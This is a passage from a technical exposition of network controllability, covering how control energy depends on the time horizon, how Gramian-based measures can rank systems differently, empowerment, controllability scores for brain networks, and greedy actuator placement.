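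Halving the time therefore multiplies the energy by 8 with two stages and by 32 with three. With two stages, the cart needs four times the acceleration to cover the same distance in half the time. Energy is the square of the input added up over time, so four times the input for half as long takes 16/2 = 8 times the energy. With three stages, the input must be eight times as large, so the energy is 64/2 = 32 times as large.

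Seidman (1988), in *How violent are fast controls?*, proved that the worst-case energy for every controllable linear system grows as 1/T^(2K+1) as the time allowed, T, approaches zero. Here K is the smallest number for which the columns of B, AB, …, AᴷB span all dimensions. If every node of a network is a driver, K is 0, and halving a short T only doubles the worst-case energy. With one driver and n nodes, K is n − 1, so halving a very short T in a ten-node network multiplies the worst-case energy by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

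How much more effort a faster transfer needs also depends on how effort is measured. A sequel, *How violent are fast controls? II* (1998), gives the exponents for other measures. Halving the cart's time raises its peak input fourfold and its control energy eightfold, but only doubles its total input. Klickstein and colleagues simulated networks of 500 nodes, half of them drivers, and found that the worst-case energy rose much more steeply with the share of nodes targeted when the time horizon was short.

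One can also optimise the arrival time instead of fixing it in advance. Webb and van den Berg (2012), in *Kinodynamic RRT*, plan robot movements by adding the time taken to the control energy and picking the arrival time with the smallest total. For the cart, T + 12/T³ is smallest at about 2.45 seconds. If the cart has to arrive moving at one metre per second instead of standing still, the best time is about 1.65 seconds. With this method T no longer has to be assumed, but someone must still decide how to weigh a second against a unit of control energy.

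### Scaling laws for networks

Three years before *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, worked out how the energy depends on T in undirected networks with a single driver. They bounded it from below by the energy for the easiest direction and from above by the energy for the hardest. Their main formulas concern the return to rest. Their supplement gives the laws for leaving rest, in which growing and fading patterns change places:

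| Horizon and network | Easiest direction | Hardest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Short, any network | falls as 1/T | falls as a very high power of 1/T |
| Long, every pattern fades | constant | constant |
| Long, one pattern persists and the rest fade | falls as 1/T | constant |
| Long, some patterns fade and some grow | falls exponentially | constant |
| Long, one pattern persists and the rest grow | falls exponentially | falls as 1/T |
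| Long, every pattern grows | falls exponentially | falls exponentially |

Where the energy falls exponentially, it falls as e^(−2λT), where λ is the growth rate of the fastest-growing pattern for the easiest direction and of the slowest-growing pattern for the hardest. The short regime changes to the long one at a time of about 1/(2|λ|), where λ is the rate of the pattern that dominates the bound. For directed networks, the real parts of the eigenvalues of A replace these rates.

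The simulations of Yan and colleagues fit these laws closely. In networks of 500 nodes with a growing pattern, the logarithm of the energy for the easiest direction should have fallen by 4 per unit of time, and it fell by 3.99. For the hardest direction, they used networks of 20 nodes and steered them back to rest. At short horizons the energy fell roughly as T⁻³⁶, so doubling the time cut it by a factor of about 69 billion. The exponent of 36 is close to the 39 that Seidman's formula gives for 20 nodes and one driver in the limit of vanishing time.

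When the time allowed was long, steering in the hardest direction took much more energy in networks with a few highly connected nodes than in purely random ones. Yan and colleagues attribute this to nodes in similar positions, which respond alike and so take a lot of energy to drive to different states, even when more time is allowed.

They calculated their constants for the hardest direction numerically. Duan and colleagues later derived approximate formulas for these constants that work for any number of drivers. When every node is a driver, the energy needed is about 1/T when T is small, even in the hardest direction. In their example of 50 nodes, whose patterns fade at rates between 5 and about 14, the energy levels off at between 10 and 28 units as T grows, depending on the direction. It levels off at a far higher value in a large network with few drivers.

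### Slow patterns take less energy

The minimum energy needed, however long the time allowed, depends on the system's time constants. A pattern's time constant is the time it takes to fade to about 37% of its size, or to grow to about 2.7 times its size, and it equals 1 divided by the absolute value of the real part of the matching eigenvalue of A. Lindmark and Altafini tested this on random networks of 1,000 nodes with randomly placed drivers. They chose link strengths that moved the real parts of the eigenvalues closer to zero, which lengthens the time constants. By their combined measure of the energy needed to leave rest and to return to it, slower networks needed less energy, both in the worst case and on average, whatever the number of drivers.

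Models of real power grids behaved the same way. A grid with little damping swings for a long time after a disturbance, so small pushes can build on one another. Lindmark and Altafini varied the damping over four orders of magnitude and found that the control energy needed rose with it.

Slow fading also lets inputs of limited size reach more distant states. If a heater can add at most 1 degree per hour, a room that keeps half its warmth each hour stays less than 2 degrees above the outdoor temperature however long the heater runs, while a room that keeps 99% can approach 100 degrees above it. Lindmark and Altafini note that, in general, inputs of limited size can reach every state of a controllable system from rest only if no pattern fades.

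They compared the networks over an unlimited horizon because their speeds differed so widely that any fixed deadline would have been arbitrary. But this choice favours slow systems. In the one-number example, slowness saves no energy over one step but saves 97% over an unlimited number of steps.

### Drift during the horizon

Allowing more time never raises the energy needed to steer a system from rest, because the system can stay at rest without using control energy and start later. The same is true of a return to rest, because the system can arrive early and stay there. With other starts and targets, a longer horizon can raise the energy needed, because the system drifts in the meantime.

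The energy then depends on the gap between the target and the state that drift alone would produce. Webb and van den Berg's formula counts a constant outside push as part of the drift. Suppose a boat's input is its speed through the water, in kilometres per hour, and a current carries it at 0.1 kilometres per hour. To reach a point one kilometre upstream in T hours, the boat must close a gap of 1 + 0.1T kilometres, which takes (1 + 0.1T)²/T units of energy. That is 1.21 for one hour, 0.4 for ten and 0.625 for forty. Beyond ten hours, the energy rises because countering the extra drift adds more than the slower pace saves. For a point one kilometre downstream, the energy is zero at ten hours, because the current alone carries the boat there, and 0.225 at forty, because the boat must push against the current to avoid overshooting.

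The same reasoning applies to a system that starts away from rest and tends to return to it. Keeping the system in its starting state takes more energy the longer the time horizon, but letting it return to rest takes none.

### Targets that must be held

Control energy includes only the effort made up to the deadline. A room that reaches one degree on time but keeps only half its warmth each hour will fall to half a degree an hour later without further heating. Holding it at one degree takes an input of 0.5, or 0.25 units of energy, every hour. If the room keeps 99% of its warmth, holding it there takes an hourly input of 0.01, or 0.0001 units of energy. The fast-fading room therefore needs 2,500 times as much energy as the slow one to hold the target, compared with about 38 times as much to reach it when time is unlimited.

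A network can reach some states that it cannot hold. In two hours, the tenant of the two-room flat can warm the far room by one degree and bring the near room to the outdoor temperature. An hour later the far room has lost half its warmth, whatever the tenant does in the near room during that hour. To keep the far room at one degree, the near room must stay at 2.5 degrees, which takes an input of 1.05 and about 1.1 units of energy every hour. In a stable network with m separate drivers, constant inputs can hold only an m-dimensional space of states, even if the network is controllable in all n dimensions.

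Brain researchers estimate the effort of maintaining a state by using the same state as start and target. The plain least-energy formula then gives too low a figure. For the room that keeps half its warmth each hour, starting at one degree and ending at one degree ten hours later takes about 0.75 units, while holding it at one degree throughout takes 2.5. The least-energy plan lets the room cool almost completely and reheats it at the end. *Exploring the Role of the Rich Club in Network Control* also uses the same start and target to compute the stability of brain states, but its method penalises the length of the path as well as the energy, which discourages plans that leave the state and return to it.

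Physics has a similar result for dissipated energy rather than squared inputs. *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (2017) derives the minimum rate at which a controller must dissipate energy to keep a system away from thermal equilibrium. The rate rises with the distance from equilibrium and with the speed at which the system would relax if left alone. It also rises with precision. When the controller keeps a system in one chosen state, each tenfold cut in the probability of finding it elsewhere adds about the same amount to the rate. In both cases, holding a state takes energy because the controller must counteract the system's own motion.

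### How the horizon can reverse a ranking

Suppose a town wants each resident to use one litre less water a day. An app sends reminders, which work at once, but only half of their effect carries over to the next day. A school programme changes habits. A unit of its input saves only a tenth as much at first, but 99.9% of the saving carries over. Only the total saving matters, and a unit of input stands for the same effort in both cases. Acting alone, each needs this much energy to achieve the saving on the last day:

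| Days allowed | App | School programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 14.4 |
| 155 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3,650 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The app needs about a nineteenth of the school's energy over a week, but almost four times the school's energy over ten years. The town and the two actors are the same in both cases, and no single value of T is correct for judging the actors' capacity in general. If the programme also took a month to set up, it would need infinite energy to meet a one-week deadline, but its energy over ten years would hardly change.

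Published comparisons also show such reversals. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* measures the effective number of directions that driver sets can steer, and compares sets chosen from the shape of the brain's wiring with other sets. When the model's activity faded quickly, the shape-based sets did worse than the others with an unlimited horizon, but better in all 70 subjects with a horizon of one time unit. Scores for single nodes can also change. Sato (2026) shows in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design* that some nodes lose weight as the horizon grows.

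Umezu and Sato recommend using the actual deadline where there is one. Otherwise, they regard any finite T as arbitrary and propose the unlimited horizon as a common reference. That makes results reproducible, but in the town the school would always rank first, even for someone who needs the water next week. When no deadline is given, it is more informative to report the energy for several horizons and the horizon at which the ranking changes.

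The horizons must also be in real units of time. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* sets its model's time scale by matching the fastest pattern to the hundredth of a second that signals take to travel between connected regions. The computed control was fairly precise for horizons of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and extremely imprecise beyond 2 seconds, so a longer horizon may lower the minimum energy in theory but make the computed input useless.

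In the town, having to hold the target affects the energy needed even more than the deadline does. The app's figure of 0.75 for ten years is for a plan that does almost nothing until the last few days. If the saving must begin within a week and then last, maintaining it takes 0.25 units of energy a day with the app and 0.0001 with the school. The school needs more energy at first because it acts slowly, but after 55 days its total is lower than the app's. Over ten years, the school needs about 15 units and the app more than 900.

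## Reducing the Gramian to a single number

Even with the time horizon fixed, one system may be easier to steer than another in some directions and harder in others. To rank systems or sets of drivers, researchers reduce W to one number. The usual ways of doing so can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

Suppose a town council describes its town by two numbers: average income, in dollars a week, and average opinion of the council, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can run either of two schemes, and a unit of input takes the same effort in both. The grant scheme's Gramian is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 0.1), so one unit of control energy can raise income by 10 dollars or opinion by about 0.3 points. The education scheme's Gramian is diag(1, 1), so the same energy can raise income by one dollar or opinion by one point.

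| Measure | Better when | Grants | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | high | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trace of the inverse | low | 10.01 | 2 |
| Trace | high | 100.1 | 2 |
| Determinant | high | 10 | 1 |

Education ranks higher by the smallest eigenvalue and the trace of the inverse, and grants rank higher by the trace and the determinant.

### Worst-case and average energy

The worst-case energy, the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, is 10 units for the grants and 1 for education. The measure suits someone who must be ready for any target, but it depends only on the hardest direction. A scheme with W = diag(0.1, 0.1) would have the same worst-case energy as the grants, although it needs a thousand times as much energy to raise income. The hardest direction may also be irrelevant to any target people want to reach.

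The trace of the inverse, tr(W⁻¹), is the sum of 1/λ over all eigenvalues λ of W. Dividing it by n gives the average energy needed to reach a target drawn at random from all those one unit away. For such targets the average of xx′ is the identity matrix divided by n, so the average of x′W⁻¹x is tr(W⁻¹)/n. This average is about 5 for the grants and 1 for education. In *Network Design for Controllability Metrics*, Becker, Pequito and colleagues (2019) set limits on both the worst-case energy and the average, then adjust the link strengths, keeping the drivers fixed, until the network meets those limits.

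The hardest direction contributes 10 of the total energy of 10.01, so it almost entirely determines the average. A random target almost always includes some movement in that direction, so nearly all random targets require a lot of energy. The average may not be typical of the targets that people actually choose, because those may avoid the hardest direction.

If the system is not controllable, W has no inverse and the average energy is infinite. Summers and colleagues mention a substitute, the trace of the pseudo-inverse, which covers only the reachable directions. Lower scores are better, but a scheme's score can fall when it loses influence. If the grants stopped affecting opinion, W would become diag(100, 0) and the score would fall from 10.01 to 0.01.

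### Why a large trace does not guarantee control

The trace, tr(W), is the sum of the eigenvalues themselves, so it comes mostly from the easy directions. Pasqualetti and colleagues relate it to the average energy by an inequality:

tr(W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/tr(W)

A large trace therefore only reduces the lower bound on the average energy. For the grants, that bound is 0.02 and the true average is 250 times higher, whereas for education both are 1.

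A large trace also does not guarantee that the system is controllable, because a sum can be large even when one of its terms is zero. A scheme with W = diag(100.1, 0) has the same trace as the grants but cannot change opinion at all. Similarly, if perfect insulation separated the two rooms of the flat, doubling the strength of the unit in the near room would quadruple the trace but would not warm the far room. In tests by Pasqualetti and colleagues, choosing drivers to maximise the trace often gave a poor worst-case energy.

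The trace measures amplification. W is also the covariance of the state when the drivers receive random noise of unit variance, so its trace is the total variance that this noise produces. The trace also equals the total squared response to a unit impulse at each input, and engineers call its square root the H₂ norm. Nazerian, Asllani and colleagues (2025) use the trace in *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* to test whether real networks pass incoming signals on or damp them. They compared the trace for each network's real input nodes with the traces for 10,000 random sets of nodes of the same size, and concluded that many food webs, signalling pathways and gene networks amplify signals from their inputs, while power grids suppress them. A small trace is an advantage in a power grid because many of the signals there are unwanted disturbances.

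The trace is also the easiest of the four measures to maximise, because each input adds a fixed amount to it, whereas an input's contribution to the log-determinant shrinks as other inputs are added.

### Volume

The log-determinant, log det W, is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. The states reachable with one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to the square root of det W. In two dimensions this volume is an area, π√(det W), which is 9.9 for the grants and 3.1 for education. Researchers usually take the logarithm because the product of many small eigenvalues soon becomes too small for a computer to represent.

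If some direction cannot be reached, the ellipsoid is flat, its volume is zero and the log-determinant is minus infinity. A finite log-determinant therefore guarantees controllability, which a large trace does not. But the volume can be large even when one direction takes a lot of energy to reach. A scheme with W = diag(1,000, 0.01) has the same determinant as the grants, although its worst-case energy is 100 instead of 10. In a system with 100 state variables, raising 99 of the eigenvalues by a fifth offsets the effect on the determinant of a 69-million-fold fall in the last one.

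### How the choice of units changes the ranking

If the council starts to measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, every opinion figure grows tenfold. The opinion entry of W grows a hundredfold, because it depends on the squares of those figures. The grants then have W = diag(100, 10) and education has W = diag(1, 100), although neither the town nor the schemes have changed.

| Measure | Better when | Grants | Education |
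|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | high | 10 | 1 |
| Trace of the inverse | low | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Trace | high | 110 | 101 |
| Determinant | high | 1,000 | 100 |

The grants now rank above education by the smallest eigenvalue and the trace of the inverse. They still have the larger trace, but their lead has shrunk from fiftyfold to 9%. Education would have the larger trace if the unit of opinion were more than about 10.5 times smaller than the original. Only the ratio of the determinants is unchanged, at ten to one.

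A change of units multiplies both determinants by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This is also true of any reversible linear change of variables, such as replacing two people's incomes with their average and their difference.

Physical systems have this problem too. *From Controllability to Information* (2025) computes W for a damped oscillator whose state is a position and a velocity, and points out that the two diagonal entries have different units. The trace still adds them. For an oscillator with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second and a tenth of critical damping, W is diag(0.0025, 0.25) when position is in metres and velocity in metres per second, so velocity supplies 99% of the trace. If position is in centimetres and velocity is still in metres per second, W is diag(25, 0.25) and position supplies 99%.

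An engineer can often choose a scale for each quantity by asking how far it may stray before something breaks. Income and opinion have no such natural scale. Whoever writes the questionnaire chooses the numbers on an opinion scale, and income can be weekly or yearly, per person or per household. A claim that one scheme gives more control than another "on average" or "in the worst case" therefore depends partly on how many points of opinion count as much as one dollar.

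The log-determinant avoids this choice only if both Gramians describe the same variables in the same units. Suppose two towns have average incomes of 500 and 1,000 dollars a week. Switching from dollars to percentages divides small income changes by 5 in the first town and by 10 in the second, so the ratio of the towns' determinants changes by a factor of four. The determinant also depends on which variables the state includes. If the council adds a survey question that people answer almost exactly as they answer the existing one, W gains an eigenvalue close to zero and the log-determinant falls sharply, even though the scheme affects the town as before.

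The energy needed to reach a specific target does not depend on the units of measurement. Raising income by 20 dollars and opinion by half a point on the original scale takes an energy of 6.5 with the grants and about 400 with education, whatever scale the council uses for its records.

### Measures tied to a purpose

If only some features of the state matter, one can reduce W to those features before summarising it. The chosen outputs are y = Rx, where each row of R selects one state variable or combines several, for instance into an average. The Gramian of the outputs is RWR′. If each row of R selects one target node, RWR′ contains only the rows and columns of W for those nodes. Sato (2025) explains in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* that an input can bring the outputs to any chosen values exactly when RWR′ is invertible, which is a weaker condition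 than controllability of the whole state. The volume and the average energy have the same meaning as before, but for outputs instead of states.

With a single output, RWR′ is a single number, so units can no longer affect the ranking. If the council cares only about opinion, RWR′ is 0.1 for the grants and 1 for education, so education needs a tenth of the energy that the grants do. If it cares only about income, the grants need a hundredth of the energy that education does. With several outputs, units can affect the ranking again.

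Another approach keeps the whole state but weights the directions by how much they matter. Sato (2026), in *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, starts from the gap z between the target and the state that drift alone would produce. Closing it takes z′W⁻¹z units of energy. If the starting state or the target is uncertain, the expected energy is

tr(W⁻¹M), where M is the average of zz′.

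This expectation is the energy needed to close the average gap plus an extra amount due to the scatter around that average. It depends only on the means and covariances of the starting and final states. The ordinary average energy is the special case in which the system starts from rest and every direction is equally likely.

This formula also shows the effect of choosing units. On the original scale, let M = diag(1, 0.01), which means that a typical target moves income by a dollar and opinion by a tenth of a point. The expected energies are then 0.11 for the grants and 1.01 for education, the same figures that the trace of the inverse gave after the change of scale. Using the plain trace of the inverse means assuming that people want changes of equal numerical size in every variable. Writing out M makes that assumption explicit, so readers can dispute it, and a change of units no longer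 affects the result because M changes together with W.

### Steering against noise

A steered change may be hard to tell from changes that happen anyway. Suppose that by the deadline, random disturbances have added noise of variance σ² to each state variable. Suppose also that whoever sets the inputs picks each one independently at random, with mean zero and variance P. The inputs then spread the final state with covariance PW, and the noise adds σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Comparing the determinants with and without the inputs gives the amount of information that the final state contains about them:

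½ log det(I + (P/σ²)W)

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and each extra bit roughly doubles the number of outcomes an observer can tell apart. If P and σ² are both 1, the result is 3.4 bits for the grants, or about ten distinguishable outcomes, and 1 bit for education, or two outcomes.

When the inputs are weak compared with the noise, the formula is nearly proportional to the trace of W. When they are strong, it is nearly ½ log det W plus a constant that depends only on n and P/σ². The ranking can therefore depend on input strength. A scheme with W = diag(10, 0.01) scores above education when P is less than 8.9σ² and below it when P is larger. The formula also gives a finite value for uncontrollable systems, because an unreachable direction adds no bits.

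Noise can also provide the missing natural scale. If the noise has covariance N, the formula becomes ½ log det(I + PN⁻¹W), which has the same value in any units because N and W change together. Income and opinion are then each measured relative to the size of their own random fluctuations. This works only if N describes real fluctuations. If an analyst makes up N, the result is as arbitrary as one that depends on the choice of units.

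The formula is closely related to channel capacity in Claude Shannon's information theory. The person who sets the inputs is treated as the sender, and the final state as the signal received. The capacity is the most information that random inputs within the power limit can convey. The sender achieves this by water-filling, which gives most of the power to the easy directions and none to those where the noise is too strong. If the noise has variance 1 and the grants total 2 units of expected energy, the best division puts all of it into income and conveys 3.8 bits. Opinion receives nothing until the total exceeds 9.99 units. A high capacity therefore does not mean that the sender can steer everything that matters.

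*Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks* (2019) considers a sender who transmits one message after another through a network. Its capacity formula is also a ratio of determinants containing W, but the part of W that comes from earlier messages that have not yet faded appears as noise. Slow fading therefore makes each new message harder to read, although it reduces the energy needed to reach a single target.

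### Empowerment

Researchers on artificial life and robotics use the same quantity to describe how many options an animal or a robot has. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel through which an agent acts, and proposed it as a general replacement for goals that designers write by hand for each task. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* defines n-step empowerment in the usual way, as the maximum information, in bits, that a sequence of n actions can convey to the agent's own sensors just after the last action.

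The definition of empowerment includes the sensors. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines it as the information that an organism can imprint on its environment and then pick up again. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe it as a measure of both control and the ability to sense that control. In a linear system, including the sensors means replacing W with RWR′, where R describes them. With P and σ² equal to 1, a grant office that surveys only incomes still has 3.3 of its 3.4 bits of empowerment. An office that surveys only opinions has less than 0.1 bits, although its grants affect the town just as much.

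In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) calculate empowerment for linear systems by combining water-filling with the eigenvectors of the Gramian. The calculation needs a limit on input power, since information would otherwise be unbounded. They found that capacity levels off as the horizon lengthens, because only recent inputs still affect the outcome. The single room that loses half its warmth every hour shows the same pattern. With P and σ² equal to 1, the formula gives 0.5 bits for one hour and only 0.61 bits for unlimited time. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest that a system's own dynamics can supply a characteristic horizon. This horizon marks where extra time stops helping, which may be far from the actual deadline.

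Empowerment varies between states in a nonlinear system, but in a linear system it is the same in every state, because changing the starting state shifts the possible outcomes without spreading them. Tiomkin and colleagues explain that a pendulum with a weak motor can reach more distinct futures from near the top of its swing than from the bottom. A controller that maximises empowerment therefore moves the pendulum upright and keeps it there.

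In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to simulated robots. For each candidate plan, their program calculates a matrix F of how much each input along the plan would change the final state. In a linear system, FF′ equals W. The program then looks for the plan with the highest empowerment, adding a little noise to keep the capacity finite. A one-legged hopping robot that had fallen over got up without being told to. It settled in a crouch, which, to the researchers' surprise, had higher empowerment than standing straight.

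Like control energy from rest, empowerment concerns the states an agent can reach by the deadline, whether or not it could stay there. This is why unstable positions, such as a pendulum's upright position, have high empowerment.

### Dividing a fixed budget among nodes

Controllability scores use the Gramian to rank the nodes of a network. Kazuhiro Sato and Shun Terasaki introduced them, and Sato and Kawamura (2024), in *Uniqueness Analysis of Controllability Scores and Their Application to Brain Networks*, worked out much of the theory. They imagine a separate input at every node and a total budget of 1 to divide among them. If node i receives the share pᵢ, its input enters with strength √pᵢ, and the Gramian is a weighted sum:

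W(p, T) = p₁W₁(T) + p₂W₂(T) + … + pₙWₙ(T)

Here Wᵢ(T) is the Gramian for an input of full strength at node i alone. A node's volumetric score is its share in the division that maximises log det W(p, T), and its average-energy score is its share in the division that minimises tr(W(p, T)⁻¹). Both problems are convex, so a computer can improve an initial division step by step without getting stuck before it reaches the best one.

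Suppose the grant scheme consists of payments that affect only income, with Gramian diag(100, 0), and publicity that affects only opinion, with Gramian diag(0, 0.1). If payments get a share p of the budget, the combined Gramian is diag(100p, 0.1(1 − p)). Its determinant is largest at p = 0.5, so the volumetric scores are equal. The average energy is lowest when publicity gets 97% of the budget, because opinion is much harder to move. If opinion is measured on the scale from 0 to 100, publicity's share falls to 76%, while the volumetric scores stay at one half each.

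A high average-energy score can therefore mean that a node needs a lot of input, not that it has a lot of influence. Neither score measures total capacity, because all the scores would stay the same if every input became a hundred times as effective.

A ranking makes sense only if there is a single best division of the budget. Sato and Kawamura proved that for any matrix A both scores are unique for almost every horizon T, and for every horizon if the system is stable. The exceptions involve patterns that neither grow nor fade. For example, two nodes with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ oscillate forever. If the horizon is exactly half a cycle, an input at either node produces the same Gramian, so every division is equally good.

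The scores also depend on T. When T is very short, inputs have little time to spread, so W(p, T) is close to T times diag(p₁, …, pₙ) and both scores divide the budget equally. In a directed network of ten nodes, Sato and Kawamura found that every node scored 0.1 at T = 0.01. At T = 10,000, the volumetric scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.25.

At that horizon, one node ranked second by the volumetric score (0.17) and last by the average-energy score (0.002). No links lead into this node, so only its own input can move it. But its value does not decay, so a tiny input is enough to move it given enough time. Its average-energy score keeps falling as T grows, towards the zero share that Umezu and Sato found possible with unlimited time.

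In a symmetric network, the volumetric score is the same for every node, because dividing the budget equally is always optimal. At the optimum, a little extra budget must increase the volume by the same amount whichever node receives it. Equal division meets this condition because each node's squared weights in the network's patterns of change add up to 1. The average-energy score still varies between nodes. In an undirected network of ten nodes, it was 0.16 for a node with six links, and 0.05 and 0.08 for two nodes with one link each.

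Sato and Kawamura also scored 90 brain regions in 88 people. The average-energy score tended to be higher in regions for thinking and movement, and the volumetric score in regions for sensation and emotion. The strength of a region's incoming connections correlated at about 0.64 with the average-energy score and −0.30 with the volumetric score. The brain maps are nearly symmetric, so the volumetric ranking probably depends on small asymmetries in the data. Further evidence is needed to show that either ranking identifies the regions that matter most for steering a brain.

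Several extensions followed in 2025 and 2026. *Extension of Controllability Score to Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (Nakabe and Sato, 2025) defines both scores for systems whose state is a continuous curve, such as the temperature along a rod. It proves that best divisions exist under weak assumptions and are unique under stronger ones.

Sato's 2025 allocation scores separate the places where inputs can enter from the outputs that matter, and use the output Gramian. Targeting only some nodes can greatly change the best division of the budget. In one symmetric three-node network with two targets, the volumetric scores were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of equal. In another three-node network, where each pair of links had opposite signs, both kinds of score gave practically the whole budget to one of the two targets, although an equal division would have been optimal with all three nodes as targets. When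 the inputs and targets are the same nodes, the scores are unique for almost every horizon. In other cases, the best division is unique if different divisions always produce different output Gramians, and it may be unique even if they don't. Uniqueness matters less to someone who only wants a good division, since any of the best ones will do.

Sato tested a further score, based on the task-weighted energy tr(W⁻¹M), on the same 88 brains. The task was to move from a state associated with rest to one in which five regions favoured by the volumetric score were active. Those five regions ranked highest. Over all 90 regions, the new score correlated at 0.55 with the volumetric score and at −0.25 with the ordinary average-energy score, so the choice of task changed the ranking greatly. But the five regions were themselves the target, and an input at a region is the most direct way to activate it,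 so the test does not show that they are good places from which to steer the rest of the brain.

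## Choosing where inputs should enter

When only a few inputs are available, a designer can still choose where they enter. The placement problem is to pick, from n possible places, the set S of k places whose Gramian, W_S, scores best by some measure.

The obvious method, scoring every set, is practical only when there are few enough sets to check. A computer can quickly check the 480,700 ways to choose 7 places out of 25. But Summers and colleagues also considered where to add ten high-voltage direct-current links to a model of the European power grid with 74 buses (connection points for generators, loads and lines). A link can join any two buses, so there are 2,701 possible links and about 5.6 × 10²⁷ sets of ten. A computer that scored a billion sets a second would take about 180 billion years to check them all.

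### How hard the problem is

Finding the fewest drivers that make a network controllable is NP-hard even when energy is ignored, so a fast exact method probably does not exist. The difficulty comes from the left eigenvectors of A. Each describes a weighted combination of nodes that evolves independently of the rest of the network, so an input can change it only by entering at one of those nodes. If the eigenvalues are all different, a set of drivers makes the network controllable when every combination includes at least one driver. For example, if the combinations are of nodes 1 and 2, nodes 2 and 3, and nodes 3 and 4, drivers at nodes 2 and 3 are enough.

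Finding the fewest driver nodes that make a network controllable is the hitting-set problem of computer science. Olshevsky (2013), in *Minimal Controllability Problems*, proved that approximating this minimum within a factor of c log n is NP-hard for some constant c. A simple method that adds one node at a time achieves a factor of the same order. The worst case seems rare, since Ballotta and colleagues report that in random directed networks of up to 100 nodes, this method never needed more than two driver nodes and needed only one in over 99% of cases.

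Similar results hold for practical variants. Pequito, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem*, require the system to stay controllable when any s inputs fail, so each combination must include s + 1 drivers instead of one. *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (2026) covers inputs chosen from a fixed list of devices that may each act on several nodes.

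Choosing the fewest drivers needed to reach one particular state is much harder than choosing the fewest needed to reach every state. According to *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (2017), the efficient method with the best known worst-case guarantee is to put an input at every node. Progress towards a single target is difficult to recognise. Suppose one input pushes two variables equally, another pushes only the first variable, and the target requires a change in the second variable alone. The second input is useless by itself, but together with the first it reaches the target exactly, because it cancels the unwanted change in the first variable.

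### Diminishing returns

Because the Gramians of separate inputs add up, each place i contributes a fixed amount, tr(W_i), to the trace. Choosing the k places with the largest values therefore maximises the trace.

The other measures do not add up in this way, but some have a weaker property. A measure f is submodular if an added place never gains more when more places are already in use. For any set S contained in a larger set S′, and any place a outside both,

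f(S with a) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ with a) − f(S′).

The log-determinant is submodular. Each step of a new input adds a term vv′ to W, where v is the change that a unit of that input would leave at the deadline. The determinant then changes as follows:

det(W + vv′) = det(W) × (1 + v′W⁻¹v)

The quantity v′W⁻¹v is the least energy that the existing inputs need to reach v. As the number of existing inputs grows, this energy falls, and a new input adds less. By this measure, a new input therefore adds most where it produces changes that the existing inputs can produce only with a lot of energy.

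### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm chooses places one at a time:

1. Start with no inputs, or with those already installed.
2. For each unused place, add its Gramian to the current W and calculate the gain in the chosen measure.
3. Keep the place with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k new places.

For the ten links in the European grid, this takes about 27,000 calculations.

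If the measure is submodular and never falls when a place is added, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain over the starting score that k places can give. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) give the classic proof in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. Adding all k places of the best set to the current set would raise the score to at least that of the best set. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those places separately sum to at least the gap between the current and best scores, so one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for every such measure unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems of this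 kind have fast solutions.

When the measure is the log-determinant, the guarantee requires a starting set of inputs that already makes the system controllable, because the score is minus infinity until then. Otherwise, the measure must change. Dutta and colleagues use ½ log det(I + W), the earlier formula for information with P and σ² equal to 1. This measure is also submodular, and it is zero when there are no inputs.

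The guarantee also applies to the logarithm of the determinant, not to the volume or the energy. If the best set of inputs would multiply the determinant by about 22,000, the guaranteed factor is only about 560.

### A worked example

Take a line of four nodes in which each node passes its value to the next and keeps nothing. The link from node 2 to node 3 multiplies the value by 1.2, and the other two links leave it unchanged. Two inputs are available and the deadline is two steps away, so an input can affect its own node and the next one. The individual Gramians are diagonal:

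W₁ = diag(1, 1, 0, 0), W₂ = diag(0, 1, 1.44, 0), W₃ = diag(0, 0, 1, 1), W₄ = diag(0, 0, 0, 1)

The greedy algorithm, using ½ log₂ det(I + W), finds these gains:

| Node | Gain in round 1 (bits) | Gain in round 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.14 | already chosen |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

It picks node 2 and then node 1, for a total of 1.94 bits. Nodes 1 and 3 lose value after the first round because each shares a node with node 2's input. Node 4 does not, so its value stays the same.

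Of the six possible pairs, nodes 1 and 3 score highest, with exactly 2 bits. The greedy pair scores 97% of that optimum, above the 75% that the proof guarantees for two inputs. But a score close to the optimum does not guarantee controllability. The greedy pair cannot move node 4 within two steps, while the best pair can reach every state.

Ranking nodes by the trace does no better here. Node 2 comes first and nodes 1 and 3 tie for second, but choosing node 2 with either of them leaves one node that the inputs cannot reach.

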